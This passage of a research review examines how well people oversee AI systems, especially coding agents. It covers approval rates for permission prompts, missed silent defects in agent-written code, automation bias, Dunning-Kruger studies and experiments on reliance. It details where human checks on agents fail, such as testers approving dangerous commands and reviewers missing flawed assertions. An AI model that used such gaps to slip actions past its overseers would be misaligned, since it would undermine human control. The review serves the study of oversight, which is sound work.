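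Motivation is also hard to separate from knowledge in this comparison, because experts both care more and know more about tasks from their own work. In the emissions experiment, the same workers, on the same pay, caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another, which suggests that knowledge can matter a great deal even when motivation doesn't change. Difficulty may contribute too, since most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future. Counting positive and negative results is also a poor way to judge the size of an effect, especially since studies of experts tend to be small and could miss a modest one.

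Low stakes probably inflate the figures from crowd workers, but by an unknown amount. The biologist with the faulty merge fits neither group. The biologist cares about the answer, as the experts do, but knows as little about the code as a crowd worker knows about emissions accounting.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent may ask permission before running each command, so the person supervising it faces many small decisions in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

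Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. A user may also reject a plan only because they want something different. To get better evidence, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

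The exact figure warrants caution because the company published it to promote an automated replacement for the prompts, and because the testers were not risking their own files. The trend within sessions is more informative. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Falling attention is the most likely explanation, since people do not forget what a dangerous command looks like during a session, but it is also possible that the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked through them fastest. If testers would have recognised 90% of dangerous commands by reading them carefully, the fact that they blocked 13.6% implies that they carefully read about 15%.

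This is much closer to an operator's failure to check than to a novice's inability to do so. But reading an approval prompt carefully isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports concerning agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

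Checking fewer actions may sometimes be sensible. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes other usage data from Anthropic, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening. The data do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

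### The researcher as overseer

A biologist who has a coding agent merge two trial tables oversees it in the same way, by approving or correcting its plan, its request to run a script, and its result. Novice overreliance and failed AI oversight can therefore be the same event. Approving the script doesn't show whether the merge kept all the patients, so the biologist's real chance to catch missing patients comes when reviewing the plan or the result.

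*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes professional developers who have difficulty reviewing code written by agents and treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review code written by an AI agent. Each of 36 participants, all of whom knew at least basic Python, used an agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had defects that the supplied tests caught, and two had silent defects that the tests missed. One function with a silent defect added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect without reading the code, by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. This check resembles counting distinct patients after a merge.

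Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the second round went better:

| Stage reached on tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
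| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Over both rounds, participants made some check of their own on 65 of the 71 tasks (a check rate of 0.92) and found the defect in 32 of those 65 (a detection rate of 0.49), so they missed 55% of the defects overall. If they had checked all 71 tasks with the same detection rate, they would still have missed 51%. The improvement in the second round came from better checks rather than more frequent ones, although practice may have helped as much as the feedback did.

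Lack of knowledge did not explain all of the participants' difficulties. On five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, much like the trained AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort.

More skilled programmers still fixed more of the silent defects. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Even the beginners could write simple scripts, so a researcher who cannot read code at all might do worse, at least on defects visible only in the code.

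Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. On 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average ratings were only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues add that less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Overconfident novices would be expected to show this miscalibration, but the participants did no second kind of oversight task to compare it with.

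Warning people about automation bias is one possible remedy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of it. A July 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Participants in this experiment had a similar warning in their instructions, which stated that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Seeing the agent fail may have had more effect, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

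## Experiments on self-assessment and reliance

The programmers who left silent defects in their code were usually confident that it was right. The evidence doesn't clearly support the popular explanation that the Dunning-Kruger effect leads unskilled people to accept an AI's mistakes. That explanation requires both that low skill makes people overestimate themselves and that overestimating themselves makes them accept more wrong answers. The evidence for the first step is mixed, and in the experiment that looked most directly at the second, people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less.

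### Jokes, logic and grammar

In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates and asked them to estimate their percentile rank among their fellow students. One test, taken by 45 students, had 20 questions from a Law School Admission Test preparation guide. The 11 lowest scorers averaged the 12th percentile but put their scores at the 62nd. They believed they had answered an average of 14.2 questions correctly, but the actual average was 9.6. The highest scorers averaged the 86th percentile and put their scores at the 68th.

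Two other tests gave similar results. In one, 65 students rated jokes, with professional comedians' ratings as the standard. The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 58th percentile but scored at the 12th. In the other, 84 students corrected grammar, and the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 61st percentile but scored at the 10th.

A less famous part of the grammar study more closely resembles checking an AI's work. Four to six weeks after the test, the 17 lowest and 19 highest scorers came back, and each graded five classmates' answers. The correlation between their grades and the classmates' actual scores averaged 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers were therefore also worse at judging other people's grammar, which in this comparison means a lower detection rate. They didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

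### What blind guessing would look like

Much of the famous pattern would appear even if low scorers had no special difficulty in judging themselves. As Scientific American points out, the bottom quarter of any group averages the 12.5th percentile by definition. Suppose that nobody in a class has any idea how they did, and that everyone guesses the 65th percentile because people tend to think they are a bit better than average:

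| Quarter of the class | True average percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

In the logic test, the real errors were +50 for the bottom quarter and −18 for the top.

Luck adds to the effect through regression to the mean. A student who would normally answer 12 questions correctly might score 9 on a bad day and guess 12. This counts as an overestimate of three, although 12 was a fair guess. Sorting students by their scores puts many of the unlucky ones in the bottom quarter. The ends of the scale also contribute, because someone who scores close to zero has little room to guess too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

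Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection about regression and replied that regression alone would make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, whereas the top quarter's were much smaller. That is correct, but regression combined with optimism shared by everyone makes the errors unequal. If everyone in the invented class guessed the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate by an average of 37.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate by the same amount. Raising every guess by 15 points produces the unequal errors in the table.

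Their better reply was a training experiment. After 140 students solved ten logic puzzles, half of them received a ten-minute lesson on solving such puzzles, and then all of them reviewed their own answers. The lesson helped low scorers recognise their limitations, which it should not have done if they had overestimated themselves only because of where their scores happened to fall. This is good evidence that knowledge helps people judge their own answers, but weaker evidence that ignorance caused the original overestimates, because someone who had been blindly guessing how well they did would also guess better after learning the method.

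McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, separated these explanations with 151 students and graduates. Participants solved 48 puzzles, choosing the missing shape from two options, and then 90 more, rating their confidence after each of these. The researchers used the first set to rank skill and the second to measure overestimation, so one run of bad luck could not make the same person look both unskilled and overconfident. Less skilled people still overestimated their rank more (a correlation of −0.57). They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning had proposed.

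But that difficulty did not explain the overestimation. When McIntosh and colleagues modelled its sources, nearly all of it came from the low scores themselves, and differences in self-insight slightly reduced it. Poor performers also gave lower confidence ratings than good performers. They conclude that the dual-burden explanation is wrong and that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact.

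Both sides accept that good performers felt much surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, while poor performers felt almost equally unsure of both. This may matter more to someone checking code than the cause of the overestimation. A novice with the same difficulty could not use doubt to decide which parts of a script to check, even if the novice was modest overall.

Dunning still defends the Dunning-Kruger effect. In an interview republished by the University of Michigan, he says it is most worrying in tasks such as logic, where doing the task and judging it take much the same skill. Golf is different because even a terrible player can see where the ball lands. By this reasoning, a biologist needs much the same skill to check a merge script line by line as to write it. Counting the patients in the merged table would let the biologist spot a wrong total without that skill.

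### Overestimators who ignored good advice

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked 249 online participants multiple-choice questions about short arguments. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. In each batch of six questions, the AI was right on four. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and 101 of them overestimated on the first batch.

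| Average on the first batch | Underestimated themselves | Accurate | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Overestimators switched least, the opposite of what the popular account predicts, and lost many points by rejecting good advice. Switching less didn't protect them from bad advice either, although the difference between 27% and 41% was not statistically significant. The last row rests on few cases, because each person saw only two wrong AI answers in the batch and could resist one only after getting that question right alone.

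Part of the result comes from how He and colleagues measured overestimation. For example, two people who would each get three questions right alone might both guess that they finished with four. One always follows the AI and scores four, so the guess is accurate. The other ignores the AI, scores three, and counts as an overestimator, even though both rated themselves the same. Because the AI was better than most participants, ignoring it lowered people's scores and made the same guess a larger overestimate. The experiment therefore shows that overestimation and low reliance go together, but not that overestimation causes low reliance.

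A similar problem affects the tutorial that He and colleagues tested as a remedy. Half of the participants answered four more questions, with feedback that explained their mistakes. Among those who had overestimated themselves, accuracy then rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. Among those who had underestimated themselves, it fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the underestimators the false impression that they were better than the AI, or made them less willing to rely on it by showing its mistakes. But people who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and their next score is likely to be lower with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy on the second batch of questions. It did seem to make self-estimates more accurate. Among people who had misjudged themselves,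 the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, though regression to the mean would account for some of this too.

### Confidence in oneself, in the tool and in one's checking

Even with these problems, the direction of the main result makes sense. Someone who already has an answer and sees the AI disagree must decide which is more likely to be right, so they should rely on the AI less when they are confident in their own skill and more when they are confident in the tool. Suppose two people both think the AI is right 70% of the time. One is 80% sure of their own answer and keeps it, and the other is 60% sure and switches. If both are really right half the time, the more confident person makes the mistake of relying on the AI too little.

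Trust and reliance can vary separately. In the experiment by He and colleagues, overestimators reported about as much trust in the AI as other participants but followed it less. He and colleagues also cite a study by Schaffer and others in which people who thought they knew a game well reported more trust in an automated assistant but relied on it less. A researcher who used only a trust questionnaire would have wrongly expected these people to rely on it more.

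Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly self-reported. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically about it. This suggests that some self-confidence helps people oversee an AI, perhaps because they think their own scrutiny is worth the effort.

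A biologist who cannot write a merge has no answer of their own to defend. They may be modest about their programming, and use the AI for that reason, yet still feel able to tell a good merge from a bad one by looking at the plot. This is confidence in one's ability to judge the output. It corresponds to the detection rate that people believe they have in the formula for undetected errors, and it can be far too high even when they know they cannot code. A survey of scientists' confidence in AI-written code could measure any mixture of the three kinds of confidence.

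Experiments have rarely separately measured people's confidence in their ability to catch AI errors. In a study by He and colleagues, people estimated a score that combined their own reasoning with the AI's help. Kruger and Dunning compared the grades students gave other people's grammar tests with the real scores, but not with how good the students thought they were at grading. An experimenter could measure this confidence by showing people a set of AI outputs, asking how many of the errors they expect to catch, and counting how many they do.

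The AI may also change how confident people are. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. In another experiment, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A novice who reads a fluent explanation of a merge might therefore come to trust both the tool and their own understanding of the merge. In that case, the popular account could still hold for novices, even though it fails for people who begin with their own answer.

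### Knowing a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, those who know a little to rely on it too much, and those who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

To test it, they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right. A separate index from 0 to 1 combined respondents' familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and of programming, and their answers to two quiz questions.

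According to the fitted model, the chance of switching after an AI's suggestion was 20% for people with no background in AI, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top of the index. The underlying formula makes the fall look less secure. If x is a person's score on the index, the log-odds of switching change by

1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression is largest when x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of the sample falls on the rising part of the curve. The figure of 16% corresponds to an index of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the sample included very few experts for fitting the curve.

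The raw switching rates support Horowitz and Kahn somewhat better, because they peak near the average score and decline above 0.31. But a background in AI explains little about who switches. Even with the other variables included, the model's pseudo-R² was 0.007, where 0 means the model fits no better than using the overall switching rate for everyone.

A larger difficulty is that the main analysis doesn't separate automation bias from good use of the AI. It counts someone who changes a wrong answer after correct advice the same as someone who gives up a right answer for a wrong one. An appendix comes closer to separating the two. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of consequential switches that went in the right direction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people judge when to follow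 its advice, but it doesn't show that automation bias peaks among people who know a little.

Respondents also did not estimate their own knowledge, so the study does not show whether those in the middle overestimated it. Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores to represent self-confidence because respondents saw how they had done. People with perfect practice scores switched answers 18% of the time after an AI's suggestion, compared with over 25% for those who got everything wrong. That fits the idea that self-confidence reduces reliance, but people who are good at recognising aircraft also have better reasons to keep their answers.

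### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

People in those experiments answered before they saw any advice. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, let people use AI from the start, which is closer to how a novice researcher gets code. The paper was published in a journal in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of its two studies, 246 people answered 20 LSAT logic questions with access to ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message per question.

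Participants using ChatGPT averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 on the same questions in an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the participants made its results slightly worse overall. This isn't surprising, since 59% of them described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer without further inquiry.

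Participants believed they had answered 16.5 questions correctly, an overestimate of 3.5. The second study, with 452 people, offered payment for accurate self-estimates and included its own group without AI:

| Second study, out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers they believed they had | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their expected scores by about the same amount, so it did not make them overestimate themselves more. People without ChatGPT expected 6.4 wrong answers and had 10.3, while people with it expected 2.9 and had 6.7. Someone who bases their checking on how many errors they expect would check less with AI, even though both groups made about four more errors than they expected.

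People's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones also stayed about the same. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% of the time without AI. Chance would give 50%.

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared with AI. In the plain averages, it did not. The lowest-scoring group in the first study overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the second study, the gap between the lowest and highest groups was about half as large with AI as without it, at 0.73 standard deviations compared with 1.42. The disappearance comes from a statistical model in which a person of skill θ has

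true share correct = Φ(θ)

believed share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here Φ converts skill into a share between 0 and 1, b is a bias common to the whole group, and σ is noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. If σ is 1, everyone's view of their skill moves up by the same amount. If σ is larger, beliefs bunch towards the middle, so low scorers overestimate more than high scorers. The first study put σ at 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it. Entering its estimates into the formulas gives these beliefs for two imaginary people:

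| True score out of 20 | Believed score without AI | Believed score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

In the model, AI hardly changes the weak performer's self-assessment, but the strong performer goes from slight underconfidence to overconfidence. The model also defines the Dunning-Kruger effect as bias plus noise, which is very close to the explanation McIntosh and colleagues offer as the alternative to a real lack of self-insight among the unskilled. The effect's disappearance therefore gives little reason to think that weak performers had gained insight.

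Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores more, although their scores were no better. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The correlation was weaker for the other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate their AI literacy just as they overestimate their logic. Some of the correlation may reflect a habit of giving oneself high ratings. The results don't suggest that feeling knowledgeable about AI improves self-assessment, though a course on how language models work still might.

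### Judging oneself by the output

Koch explains such results as metacognitive decoupling. The quality of a person's work is a fair sign of what they understand when they work without AI, but a novice using AI can produce expert-looking work, so output improves faster than understanding. If people judge themselves by the output, their confidence rises with it. Koch's clearest support is a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Practice scores rose 48% with a GPT-4 tutor, but the same students later did 17% worse than a control group on a test without it.

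This describes the biologist's situation well, since a tidy plot from a faulty merge looks like competent analysis. But Koch also expects AI to leave calibration no better or make it worse, and illustrates the studies by Fernandes and colleagues with a widening gap between actual and believed scores. The comparison group in the second study shows no such widening. Koch's paper is a single-author conceptual review, not a statistical pooling of results, and it lists coding among the areas that still need replication.

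Low performers also overestimate themselves when the task is to judge an AI's output. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026) studied how 506 people assessed the accuracy of AI-generated health information. Low performers overestimated their ability and high performers underestimated it, and the strength of this pattern depended on how much participants knew about cancer. Noisy guessing could also produce this pattern, as it could for the 1999 results.

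The results may differ because the tasks did. ChatGPT answered the logic questions for most participants, which brought their scores closer together and made their own skill matter less. In the health study, participants had to use their own knowledge to judge the AI's statements. A novice researcher both has the AI write the code and has to judge the result. A biologist and a programmer may start with the same script, but they still differ in the knowledge they need to decide whether it is right.

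### Measuring the same people twice

None of these experiments measured self-assessment and commission errors in the same people on both a coding task and a separate AI oversight task. Even together, they cannot show whether a biologist who is overconfident about a merge would also approve an AI's wrong diagnosis.

A study could avoid the circularity in the experiment by He and colleagues by having participants judge scripts without AI advice, then testing their reliance on advice in another field. If the correlation between the two measures were 0.2, like the one between AI literacy and overestimation, the study would need nearly 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 36 people, as in the experiment on silent defects, the correlation would have to be about 0.45 or more for the study to have that chance.

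## Experiments in which people check code and analyses they did not write

Someone who accepts faulty code either did not check it or checked it and could not tell that it was wrong. The result is the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to control one of them. The experimenter can have everyone check the code and then count the errors they find, which measures the detection rate. Alternatively, the experimenter can plant an error that everyone is able to find and count how many people find it, which mostly shows whether they checked.

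### People who had to look for mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development look for mistakes in AI-written analyses. All had a degree and used marketing data in their decisions at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Each participant read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a fictional TV company, and every analysis had at least one flaw. An AI model had written and run the code, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which Virk and Liu had corrected where it did not match the code.

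The participants had good reasons to look for errors. Virk and Liu warned them in a highlighted note on each analysis that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some of those that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead directly to a bad decision. One task was to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten noticed this, although it takes no knowledge of statistics to see. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing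 know that holidays affect sales.

Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence cannot explain these failures because they warned participants about mistakes and paid them to find them. The experiment does mainly test ability, since even participants who would normally have trusted the AI too much or not bothered to check were told to distrust it and had to check. In the formula for undetected errors, this pushes the check rate c towards 1, so the misses mostly reflect a low detection rate d. But people can distrust an AI and still be overconfident about their own checking, and Virk and Liu did not ask participants how many of the flaws they thought they had caught. Effort also varied. Some answers suggested little interest in the methods, and a bonus for the top three gives little incentive to participants who don't expect to win it.

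Lack of technical knowledge was only part of the difficulty, since finding many of the flaws took only marketing knowledge or general reasoning. Participants seem to have had trouble using what they knew in an unfamiliar setting. One objected that a model should have more data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. Participants were also better at noticing wrong steps than missing ones, and nobody listed the extra variables the AI should have created. The 20 patients lost in the biologist's merge are a similar omission.

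Ten people are too few to measure how common this inability is. Even if 26% of such professionals could spot a particular flaw, about 5% of groups of ten would contain nobody who could. Five of the ten noticed the single price, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The study also had no group without warnings and no group of data analysts, so it can't show how much the warnings helped or how much training would have helped. At least one of the flaws that everyone missed is debatable. Virk and Liu fault the AI for keeping its recommendations within the range of past values, but the task had asked for "reasonable ranges".

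In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written functions to 32 university students who had completed one introductory Python course. For each of five problems, the students read a description and predicted what a correct function should return for three inputs. They then read the AI's function and predicted what it would return. Half of the functions had bugs, and Zi and colleagues had told the students to expect some.

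The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but for only 32.5% of the functions, and they did worse when the function had a bug. Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the intended output at least once for code that returned something else. Zi and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, because the students seem to have assumed that the code worked.

A simpler explanation for some of these answers is that the students did not know enough Python to follow the code. One student had never seen the expression word[::-1], which reverses a word. Someone who cannot follow a line of code has only the description to go on, so the intended output is the most sensible guess. Eighteen students reported unfamiliar Python features, whereas only three said they had assumed the code would do as described. The experiment cannot separate trust from ignorance, because both lead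 to the same wrong answer.

Half of the students (16) said they had seen code that seemed wrong but whose output they could not predict. Six of them could not connect the bug to what the function was supposed to do. They were suspicious of the code, as the usual advice about AI recommends, but could do little about it.

### How far reading ability helps

In *Beyond Reproducible Research*, Peng proposed that an analysis should stop with an error when a merged table lacks the expected rows. Programmers call such a check an assertion. Researchers could ask an AI to write their assertions, but would then need to judge whether each one tests the right thing. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people who can read code make that judgment. Their 86 participants all knew Python, and two thirds were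 professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion about its result, and decided whether each assertion was correct.

Participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion or their own judgment was right.

One function listed the values that two lists have in common, once each. An incorrect assertion for it failed to remove duplicates, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it would accept [1, 1] and reject the correct answer, [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the error, although 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. Duplicates also caused part of the problem in the biologist's merge.

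With equal numbers of right and wrong assertions, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could therefore tell right assertions from wrong ones a little, and tended to approve when they could not tell. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards accepting what an AI writes, or that finding a fault may be harder than confirming that a statement is right. All the assertions came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have been stricter with a human colleague.

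Programmers took 123 seconds on average to detect an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. The AutoCAMS students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis also slowed down. Noticing a problem may cause people to slow down, rather than the reverse. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 50 judgments, the programmer thought the assertion was wrong and worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, the programmer had already become suspicious for another reason. Of the 12 judgments that drew on intuition, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

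Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy. Participants did significantly worse with comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions than with comments that matched it exactly. Yet the incomplete comments made them more confident than having no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). An AI can easily produce a plausible but incomplete explanation, and a researcher who cannot read code may have no other way to judge the code.

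The formula for undetected errors leaves out false alarms, which the results of this experiment suggest are common. Suppose an AI writes 100 assertions, ten of them wrong, and a programmer with these average rates checks them all. The programmer catches about five of the wrong ones but also rejects about 23 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one rejection in five is justified. A programmer whose objections keep turning out to be mistaken could easily stop raising them.

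Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, skill in Python or use of AI predicted accuracy. Everyone in their experiment could read code, so the result doesn't show that reading ability is useless. When Dissanayake and colleagues tested beginner to advanced programmers, the more skilled ones fixed more silent defects. Reading ability is probably a minimum requirement for this kind of check. The form of the assertion also seems to matter. In the think-aloud sessions, programmers often compared an assertion with the function's description condition by condition, and they did better on assertions that allowed this. A researcher who wants checks that people can judge might therefore ask for several short assertions rather than one clever one.

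### Mistakes that give the expected answer

Outside experiments like these, people decide whether to check. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested how that decision depends on the result they get. The study used a data task from the World Bank's recruitment of researchers, which 1,036 candidates started and agreed to share. The candidates were checking their own code rather than an AI's, but the data came from someone else and contained a trap.

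Candidates first read about six real trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then estimated the effect of an imaginary programme of the same kind in each of two states. Missing test scores were coded as 99, as the data dictionary explained. Candidates who left the 99s in found a clear positive effect in one state and a clear negative effect in the other, although the true effect was close to zero in both. Ferman and Finamor chose at random which of the two misleading results each candidate would see first.

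The main analysis covered 788 candidates who had already shown they could run a regression, the statistical method the task required. When the first misleading result was positive, as most of them expected, 7.8% noticed the 99s. An unexpected negative result raised detection by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 18%, which Ferman and Finamor report as "almost 20%". In both cases, more than 90% of candidates missed the problem.

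The evidence for the difference is weak. Ferman and Finamor's preregistered comparison used only the first state's result and found an increase of 1.0 point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.61). The figure of 1.4 also uses the second state's result, which they decided to include after running the experiment, and it is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). An increase is plausible, but the experiment gives much stronger evidence that few people checked at all.

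These candidates could have found the error. They had the data dictionary, they could run the analysis, and removing the 99s takes about one line of code. They also wanted the job. Some may have read the dictionary and forgotten it, and others may have planned to look again at the end, when they could revise their answers. But mostly they failed to check, and they had received no automated advice. Stronger coders noticed the 99s more often (10% of those above the median on the opening questions, compared with 4% of those below it), but they showed no sign of being less influenced by whether the result looked right.

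Mistakes are more dangerous when they produce a plausible result, because nothing about the result prompts a check. If a programme has worked six times before, a researcher has a reason to look at the data again when the analysis shows a negative effect, but not when it shows a positive one. The researcher will therefore miss a mistake behind a positive effect unless they routinely check every result.

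Selective checking can also bias a whole field of research. If mistakes are equally likely to push results in either direction, but researchers catch more of those that produce surprising results, the remaining mistakes will tend to support what researchers already believed. The bias is worst when researchers check carefully only if something looks wrong. At the detection rates in this experiment it would be tiny, with 50.4% of the remaining mistakes favouring the expected result. If researchers caught 60% of the mistakes that produced surprising results and 10% of those that produced expected ones, the figure would be 69%.

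The biologist can tell which results would be surprising as well as any programmer can, so a surprising result is a useful warning for people who cannot read code. The faulty merge gives no such warning, because the number of rows and the plot both look right.

### How using AI changes what people can catch

The detection rate also depends on how the code was written. *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) is an early description of this problem, now mainly of historical interest because the tools it studied were much weaker than today's coding agents. The researchers observed 21 students in a first programming course, using eye tracking to see what they read. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reports whether a list contains more positive or more negative numbers, and they could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types.

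Twenty students finished. Ten students struggled, and nine of them reached a working program with the AI's help. Prather and colleagues concluded that most of the ten overestimated their own understanding, and call this an "illusion of competence". One student pasted in code from ChatGPT and then asked the researcher how a loop stops. The student's program later passed every test, and the student described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor".

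In an earlier study of the same problem without AI, 11 of 31 students did not finish, and all 11 knew that they could not solve it. With AI, nearly everyone finished, so weak students lost this evidence that they were struggling.

Prather and colleagues inferred the illusion from what students said and did. They did not ask students to estimate a score or test them afterwards, so they could not measure how large the illusion was. Not every struggling student had it. One said afterwards, "I really don't understand code at all". Unlike the biologist, the students also had an automatic grader that rejected wrong programs. Students who did well often had a plan before the AI suggested anything, and could dismiss suggestions that did not fit it. One ignored 18 of Copilot's 20 suggestions.

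A randomised experiment provides better evidence that AI help reduces understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or for the complete code. All 52 then took a quiz without AI, which covered the library's concepts, what pieces of code do, and finding errors.

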